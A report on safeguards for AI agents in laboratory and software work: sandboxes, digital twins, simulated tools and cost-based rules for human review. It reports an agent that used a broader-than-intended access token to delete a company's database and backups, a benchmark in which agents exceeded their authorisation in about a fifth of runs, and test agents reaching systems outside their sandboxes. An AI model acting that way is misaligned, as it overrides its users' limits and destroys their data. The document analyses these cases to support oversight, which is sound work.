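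The most effective fix was to make the receiving services recognise repeated requests. When Sah and colleagues did this for every simulated service, the newer models recovered without duplicates in 97% of the runs they could otherwise complete, counting only faults that occurred after the service had made the requested change. The figure was 33% when only the few services that originally had this feature used it. The benchmark has only 12 test tasks, and its duplicate rates depend heavily on how many of the chosen services recognise repeats, so they don't predict what a laboratory would see. But a group can ask its suppliers whether their ordering systems recognise a repeated order number. It should also have ordinary software generate that number and store it outside the agent's checkpoint.

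### PocketOS and the missing backups

A deletion in April 2026 tested recovery on real data. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups on 24 April with a single request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted them.

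The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Techzine reports that the agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to solve it by itself, using an access token it had found. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had intended the token for a limited purpose, but it gave much broader access. The agent used it to delete a storage volume. This also deleted the backups, which were on the same volume, and PocketOS's newest remaining copy was months old.

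Accounts conflict on how much data PocketOS finally recovered. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes a partial backup with significant gaps, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. But Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway recovered the database and that the customer is running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane confirms that Railway recovered the data.

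The most likely explanation is timing. The Indian Express describes the situation "as of now", and Techzine doesn't mention Railway's recovery, so both probably describe the days when PocketOS was working from its old copy. Crane confirmed the recovery even though he had publicly blamed Railway and contacted lawyers, which makes it more credible than if Railway alone had reported it. PocketOS therefore got its data back within about three days, apparently in full, though it was Railway that said nothing was missing, and Crane's post doesn't confirm that.

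Neither the agent nor PocketOS could have restored the database without Railway. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for all its customers, whether or not they set up their own. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether Railway used one of these. He does explain that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable" on its screens, which suggests that some of them may have survived. For PocketOS, the deletion was hard to recover from rather than restorable, and it had no way of knowing on the Friday that Railway would succeed.

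Railway already had a better safeguard on its website, where a person who deleted a volume had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The same request from a program took effect at once. The company has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and to backups. This is the same idea as STRATUS moving a file to a backup volume, and it protects customers even when an agent has access it shouldn't have, but only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours. A reviewer who reads her agent's report on Friday would be too late to reverse a deletion from Tuesday.

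A laboratory that keeps its instrument files and their backups on one drive has the same weakness as PocketOS. It needs at least one copy that the agent's login can't delete, and someone should occasionally restore from that copy to check that it works. Railway's documentation describes a restore that loads the backup onto a new volume and keeps the old one, so people can still retrieve what they entered after the backup was made. This restore also removes any newer backups, so it is worth choosing the right backup first.

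Even a complete restoration came too late for some of PocketOS's customers. Live Science reports that rental firms could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars, and Techzine describes hours of rebuilding bookings by hand. A whole-file restore erases later work, which would include those bookings, so someone presumably had to reconcile them with the restored database.

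## How much can be tested in a sandbox or simulation before anything real happens?

PocketOS's agent was working in a test copy of the company's system, but the access token it found also worked on the real system. A sandbox is a closed environment built to keep an agent's actions from reaching real systems, materials or people. People also use "sandbox" loosely for any trial run, and so confuse containment, rehearsal and staging, which protect a reviewer in different ways.

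Containment means that the action can't reach the outside world, as when the chemist's agent analyses a copy of the yield data on a machine with no network connection. In a rehearsal, software predicts what an action would do and someone inspects the prediction, as when a simulated robot runs the plate. Staging means that the agent prepares the real action and then stops, leaving the email in the drafts folder or the reagent in the basket. (Programmers call a test copy like PocketOS's a "staging environment", but its purpose is containment.)

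Containment gives the chemist time to review the analysis before anything outside the sandbox changes. A rehearsal gives her evidence about consequences, but that evidence is only as good as the simulator, and rehearsing doesn't by itself stop the agent from running the real plate. Staging shows her the actual email, including its recipient and wording, while she can still stop it from being sent, but it doesn't show what will happen after she sends it.

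Staging an action can have side effects of its own. A draft pull request in a public repository is already public, and thawed cell extract doesn't stay usable for long. The group therefore has to set the point where the agent stops for review before the first step it can't undo.

### Checking a protocol before the robot moves

The simplest check examines each instruction separately, as the schema check in Ginkgo's laboratory mostly did. It can miss errors that result from several instructions together. Suppose a protocol takes 12 microlitres from a trough for each of 96 wells, and the trough holds 1,000. Each transfer is within the pipette's range, but after 83 wells the trough has too little left for the next one. Catching this requires a program that tracks the volume remaining after each transfer. Other rules can forbid combining certain chemicals, or require the robot to take the lid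 off a plate before pipetting into it.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls the underlying problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap": a command can be perfectly well formed and still be dangerous to carry out. The framework starts from an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system may operate. In a laboratory it is a set of permitted states:

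C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Here x describes the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, stocks and robot positions, and each cᵢ expresses one limit. If a reactor must not exceed 80 °C, cᵢ is the temperature minus 80. At 75 °C it equals −5, which is allowed, and at 90 °C it equals 10, which isn't. A state that breaks any one limit is outside the domain.

A proposed step then goes through a fixed sequence:

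1. The agent files a request.
2. The software reserves the equipment and reads its sensors.
3. A digital twin, a virtual model kept in step with the real equipment, simulates the step.
4. The software checks the whole simulated path against the limits, since a reaction can begin and end at safe temperatures and overheat in between.
5. The robots act while sensors compare events with the prediction, and the software aborts the step if they diverge too far.
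6. The software confirms the final state and releases the equipment.

During step 5, another layer can correct the agent's commands by replacing each one with the closest command that would keep the equipment within its limits.

In the main example in *Safe-SDL*, an agent plans to add a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, the software blocks the step, and the agent switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The design is sensible, but nobody has yet measured its effect. *Safe-SDL* describes the example as a documented case but reports no experiment of its own. It relies on other groups' systems and benchmarks, and leaves results from deployment to a future version.

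### A twin tested with food colouring

Google researchers have built and run a twin of this kind. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, VERID, which tracks every plate, lid, pipette tip and volume of liquid on a robot's work surface. Before the robot runs each block of commands, VERID copies the twin's current state and runs the block on the copy in fast-forward. It rejects commands that would overflow a well, draw air from an empty one or make parts collide. VERID checks the block again just before the robot starts, because the bench may have changed since the first check.

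All three case studies used water and shop-bought food colouring on one liquid-handling robot. In one, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent then mixed the dye with seven tips instead.

That plan passed the simulator's checks, but in the run seven of the eight channels delivered too much dye. Mixing had coated the insides of their tips with concentrated dye, which then washed into the wells and added about 41% to the dose. At first the eighth channel seemed to be delivering too little, because its readings were 28–47% lower, but further tests showed that it was fine. The workaround that got the plan through the simulator had caused an error that the simulator could not detect, because it doesn't model a film of liquid inside a tip.

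The simulation also didn't show a problem in a series of dilutions. Each step should have halved the concentration, but dye settled at the bottom of the wells, and the robot carried almost 70% of it forward instead of 50%. The agent noticed the discrepancy in the measurements and suspected poor mixing, but a human operator found the exact cause on video. With a corrected protocol, the average dilution factor at each step was between 1.92 and 1.99, close to the intended 2.

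These missed errors wasted some food colouring and a few plates. With a patient's biopsy, they could have ruined the sample, so there is good reason to run a new protocol on coloured water first. This uses tips and robot time, but it shows physical effects that no simulator models. Water and food colouring could not test VERID's rules against hazardous combinations of chemicals, and three case studies cannot show what share of errors the checks would catch.

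A digital twin might have caught both of the flawed designs that passed Ginkgo's schema check, but only if it had the right rules. One design overfilled wells. They may not have physically overflowed, so the twin would have needed to know the specified maximum volume. The other design had a units error, but a robot could still dispense the resulting mixtures without difficulty. A simulated run lists what every well would contain, so a rule about which ingredients each mixture needs would have flagged them.

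### When a language model checks the protocol

AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), relies on a language model to check its protocols (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, *AutoLabs*, 2026). A group of agents turns a chemist's request into a written procedure for a liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna. The model then reviews the procedure through either guided or unguided checks. In guided checks, it looks for common mistakes one at a time, such as the wrong array of vials. In unguided checks, it looks for any mistake in the whole procedure and can revise it up to five times. Ordinary code translates the result into the robot's file, and a person verifies the procedure before the robot runs it.

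This checks the written steps without calculating the state of the vials after each one. The robot's limits are mostly instructions in the model's prompt, and Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the model will follow them.

The researchers ran 20 configurations of the system ten times each on five experiments and compared the resulting procedures with expert-written ones. In the best configuration for chemical amounts, the typical error was about 3% of the range between the smallest and largest correct amounts. The choice of model mattered most. In the multi-agent versions, replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini reduced this error by 83%. Models without reasoning made mistakes such as treating a 1% solution of an ingredient as the pure ingredient.

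A procedure can resemble an expert's and still fail on the robot. In *Inside AutoLabs*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports that the robot fully executed only two of the five experiments. Guided checks improved the correctness of the steps more, while unguided checks were better at catching wrong amounts but could add needless steps. An expert engineer working with AutoLabs improved its results considerably but still missed some errors, including an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. A simulator that tracks elapsed time would probably have exposed that delay. When non-experts answered the system's questions, its procedures were less accurate than when it used its own judgement. Human review of the protocol is therefore a weak safeguard unless the reviewer knows the robot.

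### How well models recognise laboratory hazards

Rules and digital twins cover only the hazards that somebody has written into them. A laboratory might hope that its agent will notice the rest, such as an unlabelled bottle next to a hotplate. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The table compares trained people with the best model on each measure in the main results.

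| Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 92.0% | 78.5% (o3) |
| Overlap with the annotated list of unsafe factors | 87.8% | 38.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Overall safety score in open-ended tasks | 87.3 | 53.7 (GPT-5.2) |
| Danger underestimated in moderate- and high-risk scenes | 5.5% | 22.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The models did fairly well when they were given possible answers, but much worse when they had to find the hazards themselves, as an agent at a bench would. Maps of the models' attention suggest that they tend to overlook transparent glassware. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this test and may detect more hazards. But the gap between the first two rows is a reason not to treat a good score on a written safety test as evidence that an agent can keep a real bench safe.

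### Imitation tools for software agents

Developers can test software agents with simulated tools. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to simulate each tool. When the agent asks to send an email, the model reads a description of the email tool and writes a plausible confirmation, although there is no email account. Without building the tool or exposing anyone to it, a tester can see whether the agent would do something risky. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training agents, lists two successors. Simia simulates tools from their definitions and the interaction so far, and the Generalist Tool Model, a small model built for this task, simulates more than 20,000 tools.

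Emulating an agent's tools lets researchers rehearse its actions and contain their effects. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system for testing agent safety, the simulated tools change only values in the program's memory, without contacting real services or using real credentials.

How far a reviewer can believe the rehearsal is another matter. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven models the state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's own code, and asked them to predict the tool's response and the system's new state. The 400 test cases came from 167 simulated systems, and ordinary software supplied the correct answers. All seven models did almost perfectly on the new state when the action changed nothing, and much worse when it changed several values. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 show the pattern:

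| Values that the action changes | Response exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

When an action made three to six changes, the models usually got the response right and the resulting state wrong. A simulated stock system this unreliable might confirm that it had reserved 40 ml of solvent but fail to subtract it, and a chemist reading the transcript would see only the confirmation. The scoring was strict, because one wrong value made the whole state count as wrong, and the models were not in their reasoning modes. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task also predicted states better than any of the seven models. Still, the models were least reliable on actions that change the state, which are the ones that most need testing in advance.

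Writing the imitation tools in ordinary code takes more work but seems to give better results. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares such tools with the real ones from the same starting state. The imit_tools' responses were about three times as similar to the real responses as those of a baseline simulator, which tended to produce generic error messages. However, this comparison only measures the wording of responses, and a tool can report a change correctly without recording it correctly.

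Emulated tests can flag failures that are unrealistic and miss ones that would happen with real tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) attributes a false positive rate of 31.2% to ToolEmu, which apparently means that nearly a third of the failures it flagged were unrealistic. The same review consistently finds more unsafe behaviour in tests with more realistic environments than in less realistic tests of similar risks. The tests differ in other ways too, so realism may not fully explain the difference. Still, an agent's safe behaviour with emulated tools is weak evidence that it will behave as safely with real ones.

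The agent also has to carry out the plan that was rehearsed. In *Gecko* (2026), an agent tries out tool calls in a simulation until one sequence succeeds, and then an agent with real tools does the task. This moves the trial and error out of the real system. But the second agent receives the successful plan only as guidance in its prompt, so it can depart from it, and a chemist who had approved the rehearsal would not have approved the departure. VERID's supervised runs locked the operator's approval to the script that had passed the simulation. This combines rehearsal with staging, so she approves a particular script after seeing its predicted effects.

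### What people can't learn in advance

A chemist tests an additive because nobody knows whether it works. If a simulator could reliably predict the yield, the experiment would be unnecessary, but without that prediction the simulator can rehearse only the pipetting. Predictions are still poor in many fields. Delley and colleagues cite earlier work on proteins designed by computer to bind to a target, where 60% to over 80% of the top-ranked designs typically failed in the laboratory, even after strict filtering by software. Missing data also limits safety checks, since a simulator can't predict the heat from a reaction that nobody has measured. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about such reactions until experiments provide better data.

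A reviewer may need to know only the worst plausible result, which is often easier to estimate than the actual one. For example, if the first test uses a tenth of a millilitre, even a violent reaction releases little heat. A lab can also run eight wells of a 96-well plate before the other 88.

VERID's third case study provides a little evidence on whether it helps agents to see early results before planning the rest of an experiment. Agents had to identify mixtures of dyes with one plate and a limited supply of tips. Some could look at results along the way, while others had to commit to the whole experiment at once. The agents working in steps had a lower error score in the first challenge (85 against 205) and a higher one in the second (307 against 142). In the third, after both kinds of agent had received notes from their predecessors, the agents working in steps again had the lower error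 (58 against 162). These are single runs, so they show only that looking at early results can help a lot but doesn't always.

Researchers can also use a simulation to test an agent's behavior, even if the simulated chemistry is inaccurate. *ChemWorld* (2026), a virtual chemistry environment, lets them replay experiments under controlled conditions. Exact repeats are harder in a real laboratory because of limits on samples, instrument access and turnaround times. A group could use such a system to check whether an agent ignores its budget or repeats failed experiments before letting it control a robot.

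People's reactions are harder to test in advance. A language model can write a reply in the expert's name, but it can't establish whether the real expert will mention the additive to a colleague. A simulation of Rob Pike might well have wrongly predicted that he would thank the agent for its note. Staging helps more here, because someone who knows the recipient can read the draft. When an action would impose more on people, a group can ask them first instead of predicting their answer, as Sakana AI did with the workshop's organisers.

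Containment can fail because people set it up wrongly. In 2026, agents under test at more than one AI company reached real outside systems that their operators had meant to keep out of reach. Calling an environment a sandbox therefore does very little to prove that it is isolated. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping real credentials out of the sandbox and having someone other than the agent check its connections before each run. These precautions are easiest with crude imitations, because more realistic sandboxes often use real tools, which give operators more connections to check.

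The final table applies these distinctions to ten research actions. A "no" under containment means the action can't serve its purpose without affecting something outside the sandbox.

| Research action | Contain | Rehearse | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse yield data | Yes, on a copy | Rarely needed | Yes, by holding back the output |
| Change a shared database | On a copy only | Yes, preferably with the same database software | Yes, as a proposed change |
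| Run a plate with ordinary reagents | No | Volumes, collisions and timing, but not the yield | Yes, before anyone thaws the ingredients |
| Test the last of a biopsy | No | The handling, with coloured water | Yes |
| Try a reaction that nobody has run | No | Only roughly | Yes, starting with a very small batch |
| Order a reagent | No | Price, stock and duplicates | Yes, in the basket |
| Spend $200 on computing | No, because sandboxes use computing too | The likely cost, from a short trial | Yes, as a job waiting in the queue |
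| Publish a software package | Running it, but not publishing it | How it behaves, but not who will use it | Yes, in a private repository |
| Email an outside expert | No | Only a guess at the reply | Yes, as a draft |
| Answer a study participant in a live interview | No | No | No, because the participant is waiting |

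## When is it worth waiting for a reviewer before acting?

An agent can prepare most research actions without carrying them out, so a group could have it stop for review before nearly every order, plate and email. Each stop leaves the robot idle, keeps a colleague waiting for a result, or interrupts someone's other work. Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on how much more a reviewer can save by checking before the action than after it.

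### The basic rule

The calculation needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is a mistake.
- d is the chance that a reviewer notices the mistake.
- L is the loss that the mistake causes.
- r is the share of that loss that the group can recover if the reviewer notices afterwards. It is close to 1 for a restorable action and 0 for a disclosure.
- c is the extra cost of reviewing before the action instead of after it.

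If the review comes later, the mistake happens whatever the reviewer thinks of it. She notices it with probability d and recovers rL, so the expected loss is pL(1 − dr). If the review comes first, a mistake that she notices never happens, and the expected loss is pL(1 − d). The difference is what the group gains by waiting:

pL(1 − dr) − pL(1 − d) = p·d·(1 − r)·L

Waiting is worth it when this gain exceeds c. In the two invented cases below, 5% of actions are mistakes, the reviewer notices 60% of them, and waiting costs $100.

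| | Order for materials | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a mistake (L) | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Share recoverable afterwards (r) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Expected loss with later review | $52 | $2,500 |
| Expected loss with earlier review | $40 | $1,000 |
| Gain from waiting | $12 | $1,500 |
| Cost of waiting (c) | $100 | $100 |

The agent should therefore send the order and let someone check it afterwards, but hold the release for review. Waiting is worth 125 times as much for the release, because the possible loss is 25 times larger and the unrecoverable share is five times larger. Even if the group could recover nothing from a bad order, waiting would gain only $60, so the agent should still send it.

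Simpler versions of this rule are common. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard cost-loss model, in which a system sends an answer to a person when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. At a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss but not if it costs 40%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits items with different losses and reviewers. Both compare review with no review. The rule above includes the share r only because an agent's group can also review later. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) models a similar effect for a buyer who can exchange a product for a fee. If the exchange is free, she has no reason to study the product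 first, and as the fee rises she behaves increasingly like someone who can't exchange it.

### Reviewers who miss mistakes or block good work

If the reviewer notices only 10% of mistakes, waiting saves an average of $2 on the order and $250 on the release, where a mistake would cost $50,000. The release should still wait, because the delay costs $100, less than the $250 saved. Waiting on the release would cost more than it saves only if she missed more than 96% of mistakes.

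When a group sets a fixed reliability target, worse reviewers lead to more review, whereas under the expected-loss rule they make waiting less worthwhile. *READY or Not* (2026) examined 496 policies for deploying business agents, each of which sends some cases to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases under review by 23 percentage points, to about 76%, and 311 of the policies then sent every case to a person. A group with a fixed target and unreliable reviewers would do better to find a reviewer who knows the work, or to keep the agent off the task.

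Reviewers also block good actions. Let f be the chance of this and G the value that the group loses when it happens. If a mistaken rejection after the event costs nothing, waiting pays only when

p·d·(1 − r)·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

Suppose a good release is worth $10,000 to the group. If the reviewer blocks 10% of good releases, the right-hand side is $1,050, which is below $1,500, so the agent should still wait. If she blocks 20%, it is $2,000, and the agent should release without waiting. Waiting is also not worthwhile if she catches 10% of mistakes and blocks 10% of good releases, because the review gains $250 and costs $1,050. These figures assume that a block is final. If she instead asks a question that the agent answers the next day, G is the cost of another day.

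Good actions usually outnumber mistakes, so even a reviewer with a low f blocks many good actions. Among 1,000 actions with 50 mistakes, a reviewer that catches 60% of mistakes (d = 0.6) and wrongly blocks 10% of good actions (f = 0.1) stops 30 mistakes and 95 good actions. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) applies the same two rates to a cheap automatic screen that decides which work a more expensive reviewer sees. At the rates above, the expensive reviewer would check 125 actions and never see the other 20 mistakes.

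The basic rule also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to notice an error before and after the action. She may notice more afterwards, when the wrong bottle is on the bench. If she catches 60% of bad orders beforehand but 90% afterwards, the expected loss is $40 with earlier review and $28 with later review, so the group should check afterwards even if waiting is free. Noticing more afterwards doesn't help with the release, because nothing can be recovered by then.

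When a reviewer can't check everything, the riskiest items may not be the best use of their time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tested ways of choosing 144 of 720 answers for review. Ranking answers by how much review could repair them selected about 102 repairable wrong answers, compared with about 43 for the competing ranking. However, in one breakdown by type of error, the repair-based ranking selected nearly all the answers with altered numbers but none that distorted a claim's scope. A laboratory that ranked its agent's actions this way could check quantities thoroughly while leaving conclusions unchecked.

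### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting for a reviewer can stop a mistake, but it may also reveal something better to do, and an irreversible action removes that possibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed this for land development. In their example, as Sunstein (2008) retells it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the authorities must choose between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to logging. Comparing the average benefits of logging now and preserving forever leaves out a third choice, which is to preserve now and decide again when more is known. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of that choice quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* also credits Henry (1974), who reached the idea independently.

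The argument applies beyond forests to any irreversible choice made under uncertainty, provided there is a prospect of learning more. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes that Arrow and Fisher themselves allowed for wider uses.

Suppose an agent wants to use the last piece of a biopsy on a test worth 60, in any unit. Waiting for a pathologist's opinion costs 10 and has an even chance of revealing a test worth 100. If the pathologist has no better idea, the group can still run the original test. The value of waiting is therefore

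0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 70

The group should wait, even though the first test was worth doing and nobody had made a mistake. But if the chance of a better test were only one in five, waiting would be worth 58, and the agent should use the sample now.

Economists measure this gain in two ways. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) defines quasi-option value as the value of learning, given that the decision-maker has postponed. In the biopsy example, postponing is worth 70 with learning and 50 without, so the quasi-option value is 20. The second measure is the net gain over using the sample immediately, which is 10 in this example and corresponds to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for investments. Adding either number to the 70 would count the same benefit twice.

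According to the original paper, irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, and the decision-maker then weighs them against the costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote it in *Quasi-Option Value* to counter some readers' view that the argument is a standing reason to avoid irreversible acts. Applied strictly, that view would leave the biopsy in the freezer until it was useless.

*Metis AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI systems and claims that a system that maximises expected value in a single calculation will commit too early. This is true if the calculation compares only "use the sample" with "never use it". An agent that also considers "wait, then choose" gets an expected value of 70 instead of 60, so it needs no extra caution. The main difficulty is estimating what the agent might learn by waiting.

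Even in environmental economics, there is little evidence on how much this matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the value they placed on being able to learn first was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

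### When only acting brings the information

The pathologist's opinion arrives whether or not the agent touches the sample, but in research the information often comes from the experiment itself. Fisher and Hanemann concede this point to Freeman and to Miller and Lad, who raised it against the original argument. If an oil company can find out whether a structure holds oil only by drilling, uncertainty is a reason to drill. But Fisher and Hanemann doubt that this is the usual case for environmental damage, and they stress that the answer depends on how much the company must drill to find out.

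*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models the same problem for society's use of AI over two periods. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 per period, but has a 60% chance of also causing harm of 20 per period. Use in the first period then loses 2 on average, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful, which waiting does not. If society can stop after finding harm, it continues only if the technology is harmless. With the second period counted at 90% of its value, continuing adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6, so starting is worth 1.6 overall. If society can't stop once it has started, the second period also loses 2 on average, so starting is worth −3.8 and society does better not to start.

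Always preferring to wait would therefore block useful experiments, even a pilot of a few wells. This argument supports running the chemist's plate much more than sending her agent's email, since the group could measure the yields without telling anyone outside.

### How general is the option-value result?

Arrow and Fisher's proof applies to all-or-nothing choices, or to benefits that rise in proportion to the amount committed. Economists including Epstein, Freixas and Laffont, and Gollier and colleagues later found that its conclusion can fail when people choose how much to commit and benefits do not rise in proportion to that amount. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews this work.

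Suppose a group has a bottle of irreplaceable serum to divide between this year and next. If it expects to learn by next year how to get more out of each drop, it may need to save less to be sure of adequate results then. The prospect of learning can therefore lead it to use more serum now, even though that use is irreversible.

Narain and colleagues reply that some of the critics' conditions are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so it can hold where those conditions fail. They call the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. Fisher was defending his own theorem, and other papers support him only in part. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds widely but fails when people are very reluctant to trade results in one period for results in another. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted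 class of preferences produces it for every kind of information. This dispute doesn't affect the biopsy, which the agent either uses or keeps. For a divisible stock, the group has to work out the amounts instead of assuming that using less is safer.

### Waiting can destroy things too

Sunstein points out that every delay is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. An afternoon spent on tennis is no longer available for work. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) identifies two other irreversibilities. Money spent on preventing damage may be unrecoverable, which favours waiting, but the damage that builds up in the meantime may also be irreversible, which favours acting.

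In a laboratory, cells can die and instrument bookings can expire while an agent waits for review. Suppose an incubator starts to overheat at 2 a.m., and the agent wants to move a cell culture worth $5,000. If it waits until morning, the cells have a 50% chance of dying, so c is $2,500. With the earlier values of p and d, and nothing recoverable, review would gain only $150. The agent should therefore move the cells, although under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme it would have to ask first.

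The same correction applies to option value. If the biopsy has more than a 12.5% chance of spoiling while the pathologist thinks, waiting is worth less than 60. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) formalizes this by separating actions that expire from actions that will remain available. Only the expiring actions give a reason to decide now, and the model compares the best of them with waiting and adapting.

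Some of the losses from waiting are avoidable. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent missing information can search for it or ask a person, and sometimes benefits from continuing to search while it waits for an answer. A laboratory agent could likewise analyse old data while an order awaits approval. The chemist can approve emergency actions the evening before by deciding where the agent may move the cells if the incubator fails.

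### Unknown probabilities and many small actions

The share of an agent's releases that are mistakes may not be exactly 5%, but applying the rule only requires judging whether p is above or below a threshold. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is worthwhile for the order if more than about 42% of orders are mistakes, and for the release if more than one in 300 releases are. Few groups could credibly claim a rate below one in 300, because an agent would need about 900 releases in a row without a mistake to support that claim with 95% confidence.

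Estimates of p have to come from ordinary work. *Jev-LiteMAS* warns that tests with planted errors don't show how common errors are. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller to choose between asking, searching, acting reversibly and committing irreversibly. It does this by trying the alternatives from the same saved state. That is a good way to learn the odds in software, but a laboratory can't restore a used biopsy sample to try another option.

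The rule lets every $12 order through without waiting for review, so 200 such orders add up to $2,400 of loss that earlier review would have prevented. The rule is still right if each order needs its own $100 delay, because 200 delays cost $20,000. But if a reviewer can check a day's orders together for one $100 delay, waiting is worthwhile when there are at least nine orders, provided that she reads the ninth as carefully as the first.

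Small mistakes can also cause later ones, as when an agent orders materials based on a stock figure it got wrong earlier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the expected harm of an unreviewed action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. If errors didn't spread this way, the lowest-cost policy would be to review everything or nothing. When the model includes the spread, an agent whose expected harm per action starts at a third of the review cost should have about a fifth of its actions reviewed. The exact share depends on how fast errors spread, which a group would have to guess at first.

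Checking a random fifth of an agent's actions works best against a mistake that the agent keeps repeating. If the reviewer notices 60% of the mistakes she looks at, each repetition has a 12% chance of being caught, and the agent will have made the mistake about eight times, on average, by the time she finds it. Eight wrong bottles may be acceptable, but eight emails containing a collaborator's unpublished data are not.

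## Where should approval come in an agent's work, and does it hold?

The waiting rule identifies the actions worth holding for a reviewer. A group still has to choose its approval points, the moments at which the agent must stop and ask a person. The chemist could have arranged her agent's week in any of three ways:

- **Approval of each action.** The agent asks before every plate, order, post and email.
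- **Campaign limits.** On Monday she approves one plate, up to $500 of reagents and no outside contact, and the agent works within those limits until Friday.
- **Automatic monitoring.** The agent starts at once, and software watches the run and pauses it when something looks wrong.

Approving each action works only if the reviewer reads the requests. Limits set for a whole campaign work only if the agent keeps to them, and monitoring works only if the software detects problems in time.

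### How often agents exceed their instructions

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it into the agent's instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents keep to such limits in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised, and expanded them into 286 test tasks. Each task comes with the user's instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that would exceed it. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent exceeds its authority by posting a reply from the user's account, with sensitive code in it, and then completes the task by reporting the correct fix.

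The team ran every task with four current models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent took at least one of the listed actions. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and program. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high effort, 19.3% at low). On matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

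Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. That goes too far, because they built the tasks around known failures and put some pressure on the agent in each one. But they also counted only the listed actions and limited each run to five minutes, so they may have missed other violations, including any that appear only in longer work. The test environment did nothing to block forbidden actions, so the results apply only to limits set by instructions.

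Agents could ask a simulated user, who refused any proposal outside the task. They asked before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't ask. Asking may have prevented some violations, but an agent that asks may also be more careful in other ways. Agents still overstepped in some runs where they asked, so an agent that asks doesn't necessarily ask about the right thing.

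Users complain more about agents that ask too rarely than about agents that ask too often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counts 276 reports of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking, and 81 of agents asking unnecessarily. These counts don't show which failure is more common, since users rarely bother to report an unnecessary question.

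### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced permission

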